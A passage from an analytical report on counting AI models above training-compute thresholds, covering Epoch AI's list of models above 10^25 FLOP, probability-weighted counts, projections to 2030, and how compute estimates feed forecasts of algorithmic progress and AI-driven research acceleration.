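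Nesov's figures for Fable are guesses, and the argument holds only if the dangerous capabilities first appear in models of that size. Even then, monitoring would mainly give governments time, since another threefold improvement would cut the compute needed for a Fable 5.0-level model to about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Monitoring would work better against a country that wanted to stay at the frontier, because a developer there needs far more compute for experiments than for any final run. An agreement that limited a country's total number of chips would restrict those experiments, unlike one that limited only the size of single runs.

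## Counting models above a compute threshold from outside

Lawmakers who set a compute threshold need to know how many models it covers now and how many it will cover in a few years. The California Department of Technology, which reviews the definitions in SB 53 every year, must also consider whether outside parties could verify that the law covers a given model. The most thorough outside count so far is Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

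### How Epoch AI searches

A run of that size takes thousands of chips, so Epoch AI started with the companies known to have enough of them. It checked all the recent releases of Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance, and looked more briefly at other developers in the database. The list also includes five models from Anthropic, which is not one of those seven companies.

To find large models from less obvious developers, staff went through test results and public rankings, including Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two answers is better. They picked out every model that scored at least as well as the weakest of GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, three early models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. For Chinese models, they used the Chinese rankings CompassRank and CompassArena and looked at every model that scored above those trained with just under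 10^25 FLOP, such as Llama 3 70B. They also checked the most downloaded large models on Hugging Face.

A high score makes a model a candidate but doesn't show that its training compute passed the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 scored well on many tests but took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a third of the 10^25 threshold. This filter also lets more models through every year, because better methods allow smaller training runs to reach GPT-4's 2023 scores. It can miss a model that used a lot of compute but scored poorly, unless one of the seven companies made it.

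Staff then estimated each candidate's compute from the model's size and training data or from the chips used to train it. When they couldn't do that, they used benchmark scores. When none of these methods worked, they judged whether the model was probably above 10^25 FLOP and left the compute figure blank.

### The 33 models

The list has 33 models from 12 developers. OpenAI has eight, Google six and Anthropic five, together more than half. Epoch AI found none in audio, biology or game-playing. It also identified 22 models that it thinks are below 10^25 FLOP but can't confidently rule out, either because the uncertainty range includes the threshold or because there was too little information for an estimate.

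Such counts usually include many uncertain cases. At the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* counted 127 known models by 2024 and another 94 that had probably passed it but lacked confirmed figures.

Epoch AI's count of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP is out of date. *Data on AI Models* dates the count to June 2025, and the page still showed 33 after the wider database had grown from about 3,000 models in September 2025 to more than 3,700. GPT-5 and Grok 4 came out after June 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that both are above the threshold. During 2024, developers announced about two such models a month. If that pace had continued, the total would be about 70 in December 2026. This is only an extrapolation, but it fits with *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026), which reported that people expected tens of models to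 pass the threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

Of the 25 models with a figure, six are within 20% of the threshold: Inflection-2, Inflection-2.5, Mistral Large, GLM-4, Huawei's Pangu Ultra and Aramco's Metabrain. Inflection reported exactly 10^25 for Inflection-2. Small changes in how staff count operations could move any of the six on or off the list.

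### Borderline decisions

Reasoning models make it harder to decide which releases count as new models. Epoch AI doesn't list fine-tuned variants of a listed model separately, but it does list o1 and o3, which OpenAI probably built on another listed model. The almost identical published pretraining losses of o1, o3 and GPT-4o suggest that this model was GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also have the same loss as each other. If each of these groups shares one base model, counting each pretraining run once would reduce the list from 33 to 30.

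It still makes sense to count o1 and o3, because they can do things that GPT-4o can't and a regulator would want to know about them. But comparing two counts requires knowing which rule each one follows. Epoch AI's projections of future model counts use the stricter rule, under which DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 count as one model.

Continued pretraining is harder to classify. Vladimir Nesov, replying in backslashN's thread, thinks both OpenAI and Anthropic do it. If a developer pretrains a model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP, releases it, and later adds another 4 × 10^25, the later version's total of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP passes a threshold of 10^26, but neither stage of pretraining would pass it alone.

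Video models have no standard tests, so Epoch AI compared them with Meta's Movie Gen, which Meta says took slightly under 10^25 FLOP to train. It excluded models released within a year of Movie Gen that performed worse. OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 did better in user preference tests and rankings, and both companies had more chips than Meta needed for Movie Gen, so Epoch AI included both models, along with Veo 3. Two Chinese models, Kling and Seedance, also rank highly, but Epoch AI thinks their developers had too few chips, so it put these models in the uncertain group.

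This reasoning depends heavily on how many chips the developer has. In its study of OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch AI estimated that training Sora Turbo, a later version of Sora, took between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP. The geometric midpoint of that range is 10^25, so Sora Turbo would have about an even chance of exceeding the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

Epoch AI used the same approach for image models and included none of them in its count. Its reference point was Stable Diffusion 3, which took less than 10^23 FLOP to train. Recraft V3 was near the top of the image rankings in mid-2025, but its developer probably couldn't afford a training run a hundred times larger than Stable Diffusion 3's.

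Gemini 2.0 Pro is on the list because it performed at least as well as Gemini 1.5 Pro and Google had plenty of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini 1.5 Pro took 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Gemini 2.0 Pro came out about a year later, and if better methods had cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of three in that time, Google could have matched the older model with about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Performance alone therefore doesn't show that Gemini 2.0 Pro was above the threshold, though Google's chip supply makes a larger run likely.

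An outside list includes an unreleased model only if the developer announced it. Meta described Llama 4 Behemoth while it was still training and never released it. Epoch AI lists it at 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP and calls the estimate preliminary. The three internal models on Anthropic's loss chart would not have appeared on any such list before December 2026. A count of released models can therefore fall short of the number a law covers, since SB 53 applies to a developer as soon as it starts training a large enough model.

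### Why counting best guesses misleads

The simplest way to count models above a threshold is to count every model whose best estimate is above it. This treats a model estimated at 9 × 10^25 FLOP as certainly below 10^26 and one at 1.1 × 10^26 as certainly above. If the errors are log-normal, the probability that a model exceeds the threshold is

P = 1 − Φ(1.645 × ln(T / m) / ln f)

where T is the threshold, m is the median estimate, f is the 90% factor, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The number 1.645 is there because 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its center.

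Suppose a model has a median estimate m of 6 × 10^25 FLOP and the threshold T is 10^26. The natural logarithm of T / m is 0.51. If the 90% factor is 3, its logarithm is 1.10, so z is 0.77 and the model has about a 22% chance of being above the threshold. If the factor is 10, z is 0.36 and the chance is about 36%. The median is the same in both cases, but the greater uncertainty makes it more likely that the true value is above the threshold.

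The table does this for eight invented models.

| Model | Median estimate (FLOP) | 90% factor | Best guess above 10^26? | Probability of being above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 10^26 | 3 | Yes | 98% |
| B | 1.5 × 10^26 | 10 | Yes | 61% |
| C | 8 × 10^25 | 3 | No | 37% |
| D | 6 × 10^25 | 3 | No | 22% |
| E | 6 × 10^25 | 10 | No | 36% |
| F | 5 × 10^25 | 10 | No | 31% |
| G | 4 × 10^25 | 10 | No | 26% |
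| H | 3 × 10^25 | 31 | No | 28% |
| Total | | | 2 | 3.4 |

Two models have best guesses above the threshold, but adding up every model's probability of exceeding it gives an expected count of 3.4. If the errors in the estimates are independent, the true number has about a 90% chance of being between two and five, and only about a 19% chance of being exactly two. Model H's median is half of model D's, but H adds more to the expected count because so little is known about it.

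Adding probabilities gives the right expected count even if the errors are correlated, but correlation widens the range around the total. It doesn't correct for medians that are all wrong in the same direction. If every estimate in the table is twice the true median, correcting them lowers the expected count from 3.4 to 2.1 and the plain count from two to one. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that outside estimates of Claude models have had a similar bias.

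The plain count is too low here because most models are below the threshold, and it tends to be too high when most are above it. Epoch AI's list has compute estimates for 25 models. If each estimate had a 90% chance of being within a factor of 3 of the true value, the expected number of these models above 10^25 FLOP would be about 21. The 22 models in the uncertain group could make up the difference, since they would add about four if each had a 20% chance of being above the threshold. Epoch AI's total may therefore be about right even if several individual entries are wrong.

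The same 25 models give a different result at 10^26 FLOP. Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have best guesses above that threshold, but the expected count is about 2.9 if the estimates are uncertain by a factor of 3. The count depends heavily on which estimate is used for GPT-4.5. The benchmark-based estimate, 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP with an uncertainty factor of about 4, gives a 30% chance that the model is above 10^26. The hardware-based estimate, 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP with a factor of 2.1, gives 97%, although the later timeline for the Goodyear data center weakens that estimate.

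These sums leave out the eight models for which Epoch AI gives no figure, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This treats each model's probability of exceeding the threshold as zero, which is clearly too low for some of them, so an analyst who wants a full count has to assign each one a probability by judgment.

### Two projections

Two studies from spring 2025 projected how many models would pass fixed compute thresholds in later years. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a four-step model and comes with an interactive tool.

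Epoch AI first projects the compute of each year's largest training run from the cluster's cost, the computing speed per dollar, and the length of the run. It starts from a cluster costing about $3 billion at the beginning of 2025. At $36,000 per H100, including servers and networking, that buys about 83,000 chips, which would perform about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at 35% utilization. In the median scenario, the largest run's compute then grows 4.6-fold a year.

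Next, the model estimates how compute is distributed among training runs smaller than the largest one, using the distribution from 2010 to 2024, when a few models came close to the largest run and many used far less. It adjusts this distribution to fit an assumption about how many models will use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. It then projects the total number of notable models, which grows 18% a year in the median scenario. Finally, it draws that many training runs at random from the distribution and counts how many are above the threshold.

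The number of models above the threshold rises quickly because the threshold stays fixed while the largest training run keeps growing. On these assumptions, the largest run would reach about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by early 2027, and any model trained with at least a fiftieth of that compute would reach 10^26 FLOP.

Kumar and Manning projected the total compute that goes into training AI models, then divided it among models of different sizes according to past patterns.

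| Projection | Threshold | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, start of 2027 | 10^26 FLOP | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Epoch AI, start of 2030 | 10^26 FLOP | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2028 | 10^26 FLOP | 45 | | 148 |
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2028 | 10^25 FLOP | 103 | | 306 |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% intervals, while Epoch AI's run from a "conservative" scenario, in which spending on the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion, to an "aggressive" one, in which it reaches $1 trillion by 2030. Epoch AI regards these as plausible extremes and doesn't assign them probabilities.

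The studies agree fairly well where they overlap. Epoch AI's median is 80 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2028 and 235 by the start of 2030, which suggests about 140 by the end of 2028. That is near the top of Kumar and Manning's interval. Both studies rely on similar historical data, so their agreement adds only a little confidence.

Epoch AI tested a simplified version of its model on past data. Using data up to 2022, its predictions for 2024 were off by an average of five models across four high thresholds, compared with 8.5 using data up to 2019. That is a reasonable record, but an error of five is large when the projection is ten, as it was for the start of 2026.

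Epoch AI's projections cover only models that would count as notable, and they count each pretraining run once. Leaving out other models matters little near the frontier, because the largest models are nearly always notable. Far below the frontier, the true number could be four times the projected one. When Epoch AI published the study, it knew of at least 324 models that were likely above 10^23 FLOP, but only 84 of them were notable and had a specific compute estimate.

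### What later disclosures do to the projections

Epoch AI projected a median of ten models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026. In mid-2025, its best estimates put two models above that threshold, and Grok 4 became the third in July. The actual number was probably higher, because GPT-4.5 may also be above the threshold and many models from late 2025 have no compute estimate, so the projection could still have been right.

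Epoch AI's median of 30 for the start of 2027 looks more doubtful. Going from 10 to 30 would take 20 new training runs above 10^26 FLOP during 2026. Anthropic has said that most of its Claude models from that year took less. At most about five of its releases could be above the threshold, and they probably share base models. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.2 is the same model as Fable 5.0 with more pretraining, and that Opus 5.5 may have a newer base. If so, Anthropic made only two or three runs above the threshold, and other developers would have had to make 17 or 18. That is possible, since Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, but it would take about three runs each from six companies. A total between Epoch AI's conservative figure of 10 and its median of 30 now seems more likely than one above 30.

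The largest training runs also seem to have grown more slowly than the median scenario assumed. At the assumed rate of 4.6-fold a year, the largest run should have reached about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP by early 2026. The largest that Epoch AI knows of is still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. Nesov expects Anthropic to pass 10^27 only with its postponed next model. A larger run could exist without a public estimate, but even one two or three times the size of Grok 4 would be well short of the 5 × 10^27 that the median scenario implies for early 2027.

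A shortage of money doesn't explain this, since Anthropic alone spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026, by You's estimate. Epoch AI assumed in its model that spending on the biggest clusters leads to bigger training runs, but developers seem to have used much of the new capacity for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers.

Epoch AI acknowledged that it had left algorithmic progress out of its projections because there was little evidence about how it affects investment. Estimates of that progress at the time ranged from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish now credits better methods with much of the recent gain in AI capabilities, according to IT之家. If developers use those methods to avoid larger runs, the number of models above 10^26 FLOP could stay low while the number of very capable models rises. A regulator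 who relied on the projections would then overestimate how many models the threshold would cover, and might raise it just as it started to miss important ones.

Projections for 10^25 FLOP have held up better, since McCandlish's statement sets an upper limit of 10^26 and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet was probably well above 10^25. Starting from 33 models in June 2025 and adding two a month would give about 117 by the end of 2028, inside Kumar and Manning's interval of 103 to 306. The total would fall below that interval only if the pace slowed.

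Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the frontier and covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. They projected that 14 to 16 new models a year would meet it from 2025 to 2028, a much steadier number than under any fixed threshold. Outsiders would find it harder to apply, however, because they would need to know the compute of the largest run as well as that of the model in question. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, equal to Epoch AI's median estimate for GPT-5. If some company had secretly completed a run of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would be 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, three times that estimate.

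## How the estimates are used in forecasts of AI progress

Projections of model counts and many wider forecasts of AI progress depend on how fast the largest training runs will grow. Forecasters fit a growth rate to past estimates of training compute, consider what could slow it down, and extend it to a future date. They then add an allowance for better methods, which they also work out from the compute estimates, so one wrong estimate can distort both the growth rate and the allowance.

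### The growth rate and its parts

Analysts estimate the growth rate by plotting the logarithm of each model's training compute against its release date and fitting a straight line. For frontier language models, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a slope of 0.7 powers of ten a year, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold annual growth. The slope is equivalent to fivefold annual growth, or a doubling every 5.2 months.

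A separate Epoch AI analysis covers models since 2018 that ranked among the ten largest. It finds growth of 4.2-fold a year (range 3.7 to 4.6) and splits that growth into three parts.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41-fold | 1.36 to 1.48 | 27% |
| More chips | 1.69-fold | 1.50 to 1.91 | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53-fold | 1.37 to 1.71 | 33% |

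The shares come from logarithms because the factors multiply. The product of the three growth rates is only 3.6 because Epoch AI lacks the chip count or training duration for some models. Among models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3-fold a year.

Epoch AI calculated the ranges by drawing 500 random samples from its list of models and refitting the lines to each one. The ranges show how much the result depends on which models are on the list, but they would not reveal an error that pushed all the recent estimates in the same direction. The split is fairly stable. When Epoch AI used only the five largest models, the share from more chips rose to 48%.

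### What could slow the trend

Each part of the growth has its own limit, and run length will probably reach its limit first. If a run takes 100 days today and runs keep getting 1.53 times longer each year, a run in five years will take more than two years, and its methods will be out of date before it ends. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth would fall from 4.2-fold to about 2.7-fold a year.

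Money is a looser limit for now. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so fivefold annual growth in compute requires spending on the largest run to grow about 3.8-fold a year. Training Grok 4 cost about $500 million in 2025. At that rate, the largest run of mid-2030 would cost about $420 billion, close to Nvidia's current annual data center revenue. By You's figures, developers' compute budgets are roughly keeping pace, growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

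Chip supply is growing more slowly than training compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, and that of the largest data center has doubled every seven months, or about 3.3-fold a year. If training runs grow fivefold a year, the share of the world's AI computing power that one run uses would double annually. Grok 4's 246 million H100-hours, spread over 90 days, would occupy about 114,000 H100s, a little under 1% of the AI chips running at the end of 2025. After six years at that rate, the share would be about half.

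An older Epoch AI study combined such limits and concluded that training runs of around 2 × 10^29 FLOP will probably be possible by 2030, with electricity running short first and chip manufacturing next. It also considered a limit set by the speed of the connections between chips. Training processes batches of data one after another, and larger batches eventually help less and less, so larger models need more steps in sequence. The study put this limit at 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 FLOP, too high to constrain training this decade.

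Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025, training compute would reach 2.6 × 10^29 FLOP by the start of 2030 with fourfold annual growth and 7 × 10^29 with fivefold. Both exceed Epoch AI's figure of 2 × 10^29. At 35% utilization, a 100-day run of that size would need about 66 million H100-equivalents, or 60 sites the size of Colossus 2. Reaching even Epoch AI's figure by 2030 would take heavy investment, so an uncorrected extrapolation is too high.

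Developers often choose to do far less than these limits allow. Lee expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be able to perform more than 225 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month by the end of 2027. At that rate, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take about a week.

### Algorithmic progress as a remainder

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do also need a rate of algorithmic progress. Outsiders can't observe that rate directly. They estimate how much capabilities have grown, subtract the part that more compute explains, and attribute the rest to better methods and data. "Subtract" means dividing here, because the quantities multiply:

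algorithmic progress = growth in effective compute / growth in training compute

Suppose a developer trained a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2022, and analysts estimate that its 2026 model took 10^27. If matching the 2026 model with 2022 methods would have taken 10^29 FLOP, that figure is the 2026 model's effective compute. Effective compute has then grown 10,000-fold in four years, or tenfold a year. The last column shows what changes if the 2026 estimate is three times too high.

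| | Estimate is right | Estimate is three times too high |
|---|---|---|
| True compute of the 2026 model | 10^27 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Growth in effective compute | 10-fold a year | 10-fold a year |
| Growth in training compute | 3.2-fold a year | 2.4-fold a year |
| Algorithmic progress | 3.2-fold a year | 4.2-fold a year |

Overestimating compute growth thus leads to underestimating algorithmic progress. The two errors cancel as long as both trends continue, since effective compute grows tenfold a year either way, but not if compute growth stalls. If a chip shortage froze training compute for three years, better methods alone would raise effective compute 32-fold at the lower rate of algorithmic progress and 72-fold at the higher one. A forecaster who had overestimated compute growth would expect the shortage to slow AI much more than it would.

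### Which errors change a trend

An error that multiplies every estimate by the same factor leaves the growth rate unchanged. If all the figures since 2022 are three times too high, compute still grew 100-fold. But the compute levels are wrong, so a forecast of when the largest run will pass a given threshold will be too early. If compute grows fivefold a year, a threefold error shifts that date by about eight months.

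Errors that change over time are worse. In the example, a threefold overestimate at the end of a four-year series multiplies the estimated annual growth factor by 3^(1/4), or about 1.3. Fitting a line to five annual estimates reduces this to about 1.25, because the fit also uses the other four points. In an eight-year series, the same error at the end would have about half the effect.

The record of training compute probably contains an error of this kind. Most early figures come from developers, such as OpenAI's for GPT-3, while many later ones are inferred. Figures imputed from benchmark scores are particularly unsuitable for the subtraction, because analysts who use them will find that closed developers have made no progress in methods beyond the reference models, even if they have. Secret training runs can distort the trend in the other direction.

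### The forecast for GPT-5

Extrapolation from earlier models clearly failed for GPT-5. According to Transformer, the old pattern of hundredfold jumps between generations implied about 10^27 FLOP of training compute. Fivefold annual growth from GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, also gives 1.0 × 10^27 for August 2025. Epoch AI's later median estimate for GPT-5 was about 5 × 10^25, a twentieth of that. Even the top of the range, 1.1 × 10^26, is only about a ninth of the extrapolated figure.

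The industry-wide trend held up better. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the largest known run grew 24-fold in 2.3 years, or 3.9-fold a year. The mistake was to expect one company's next model to follow the industry trend. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a hundredfold jump every two years would require a company to grow its computing capacity tenfold each year, which is unrealistic. A jump every three years would require roughly fivefold annual growth, which he thought might be feasible.

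The models trained with the most compute are not always the best ones. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that most state-of-the-art models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times the compute of GPT-4, which implies growth of at most 1.6-fold a year. A forecaster who assumed fivefold annual growth for those models would have overestimated their compute by a factor of almost 20 by the end of that period, and underestimated the improvement in methods by the same factor.

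### The prediction for GPT-6

In the same article, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5 because post-training would soon take substantial compute, but it acknowledged that shortages of good pretraining data or reinforcement learning tasks might hold OpenAI back.

OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that Huang said OpenAI had trained it on more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs and that 400,000 more were coming. Converting these GPU counts into FLOP requires a utilization rate, a training duration, and knowledge of what Huang counted, since he has previously counted the two dies in each Blackwell package separately. The table assumes 35% utilization and compares the result with GPT-4.5's hardware-based range of 1.1 × 10^26 to 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP, whose midpoint is 2.3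 × 10^26.

| Meaning of "100,000 GPUs" | Compute in 90 days | Time to pass GPT-4.5's midpoint | Time to pass the top of its range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 packages | 6.8 × 10^26 FLOP | 30 days | 66 days |
| 50,000 packages | 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP | 61 days | 132 days |

The prediction is probably correct. GPT-4.5's true figure may well be near the bottom of its range, which would make it easier to exceed. The main doubt is whether all the chips were used throughout the final run. Huang sells the chips and has an incentive to cite a large number, and Anthropic's disclosure shows that a developer with a very large fleet can still do fairly small runs.

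Epoch AI also thought that training compute would return, perhaps briefly, to its earlier growth trend, but the evidence for that is weaker. Fivefold growth from Grok 4 would put the largest run at about 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, five times the higher figure in the table. You's own forecast, that no new pretraining run would reach 10^27 FLOP before 2027, looks better so far. Even 100,000 full packages would need 132 days to reach 10^27 FLOP.

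### Compute or better methods

McCandlish and Kaplan at Anthropic credit better methods with much of the recent progress. Published measurements suggest the same but are extremely uncertain. Anson Ho of Epoch AI collected estimates of how fast better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability, and their error bars together ran from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's own best guess in February 2026 was tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. If training compute grows fivefold a year, compute accounts for 41% of the combined growth at Ho's best guess, 70% if methods improve 2-fold a year, and 29% if they improve 50-fold.

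The lack of compute figures is one of the main causes of this uncertainty. Some researchers pick a capability level and track the least compute any model has needed to reach it. With only a handful of usable models, this can give absurd rates of improvement, such as 30,000-fold a year. Others fit a statistical model to compute, capability and release date. Ho did this in an earlier paper, assuming that all developers' methods were equally good at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill objected that this assumption is false and that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. Ho considers the objection potentially devastating. None of the estimates fully captures post-training, because too few developers publish how much compute it takes.

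Much of the remainder may come from better data rather than new algorithms. Developers have become much better at filtering text and generating synthetic data, and Ho thinks this explains a large part of the gain. It would also explain why capabilities improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute.

Some improvements work better at larger scale, which undermines the subtraction. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a study that Ho discusses, compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold, though the experiments stopped at a scale 100,000 times smaller. If this is right, part of the progress that analysts credit to better methods came from scaling up compute, and that part would shrink if compute stopped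 growing.

Developers also use compute to run the experiments that produce better methods. So even if final training runs are found to matter less, the supply of chips could still determine the pace of progress, and total R&D compute may be a better basis for forecasts than the compute of single runs.

### AI that speeds up its own development

The split matters most for forecasts of what happens once AI does most AI research. Better AI could then find better methods, which would produce still better AI, all without additional chips. Researchers call a runaway version of this loop a software intelligence explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many models of the loop depend on one ratio:

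r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of inputs to AI research

Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each round of improvements is more than enough to produce the next. When r is below 1, the acceleration fades because ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

An error in the compute estimates can move r across that line. Suppose research inputs grow 3.5-fold a year, a rate between those of compute spending at OpenAI and Anthropic. With growth rates measured as logarithms, the 3.2-fold algorithmic progress in the earlier example gives r = 1.15 / 1.25 ≈ 0.92. The corrected figure of 4.2-fold gives 1.43 / 1.25 ≈ 1.14. In this example, a threefold overestimate of one model's compute turns a forecast of acceleration into a forecast of a fizzle. Estimates of r have other large uncertainties, so neither value deserves much weight.

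Scale-dependent methods lower r, because training runs could not grow much during such an explosion. Davidson illustrates the correction with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the apparent gain is about threefold. But if the company uses the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale of 10^25 FLOP, the 2025 methods need only 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the result, so the relevant gain is 2.5-fold. Davidson thinks the correction is small in practice because companies probably measure progress every few months, and compute grows little in that time. Ho finds the net effect unclear.

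Other limits could slow the loop even if r is high. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results might hold back millions of automated researchers.

Direct evidence from inside the companies is scarce. IT之家 reports McCandlish's view that progress may keep accelerating as AI does more of the research into algorithms, even if training runs don't get much larger. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up research there, drawing on unusual access for outside evaluators. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for people who could see it.

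### The case for publishing compute

In a December 7, 2026 article for Our World in Data, Bachler and two colleagues call for a requirement that AI companies publish the training compute of each model. They argue that without those figures, the public can't tell how much of the progress comes from compute and how much from better methods, and so can't tell how suddenly AI might improve further.

Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* had earlier asked researchers for the same thing, partly to separate the effect of scale from that of new algorithms. Published figures would remove the largest error in the subtraction described above. Analysts would still need a reliable measure of capability, and what is left after the subtraction would still combine the effects of better algorithms and better data.

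Ritchie, one of Bachler's coauthors, also made the case in a newsletter, where a reader objected that companies count FLOP in different ways and that operations on an old chip are not equivalent to those on a new one. Companies could largely address this by publishing the number format, chip type and chip-hours alongside the total, and saying whether it includes post-training and synthetic data.
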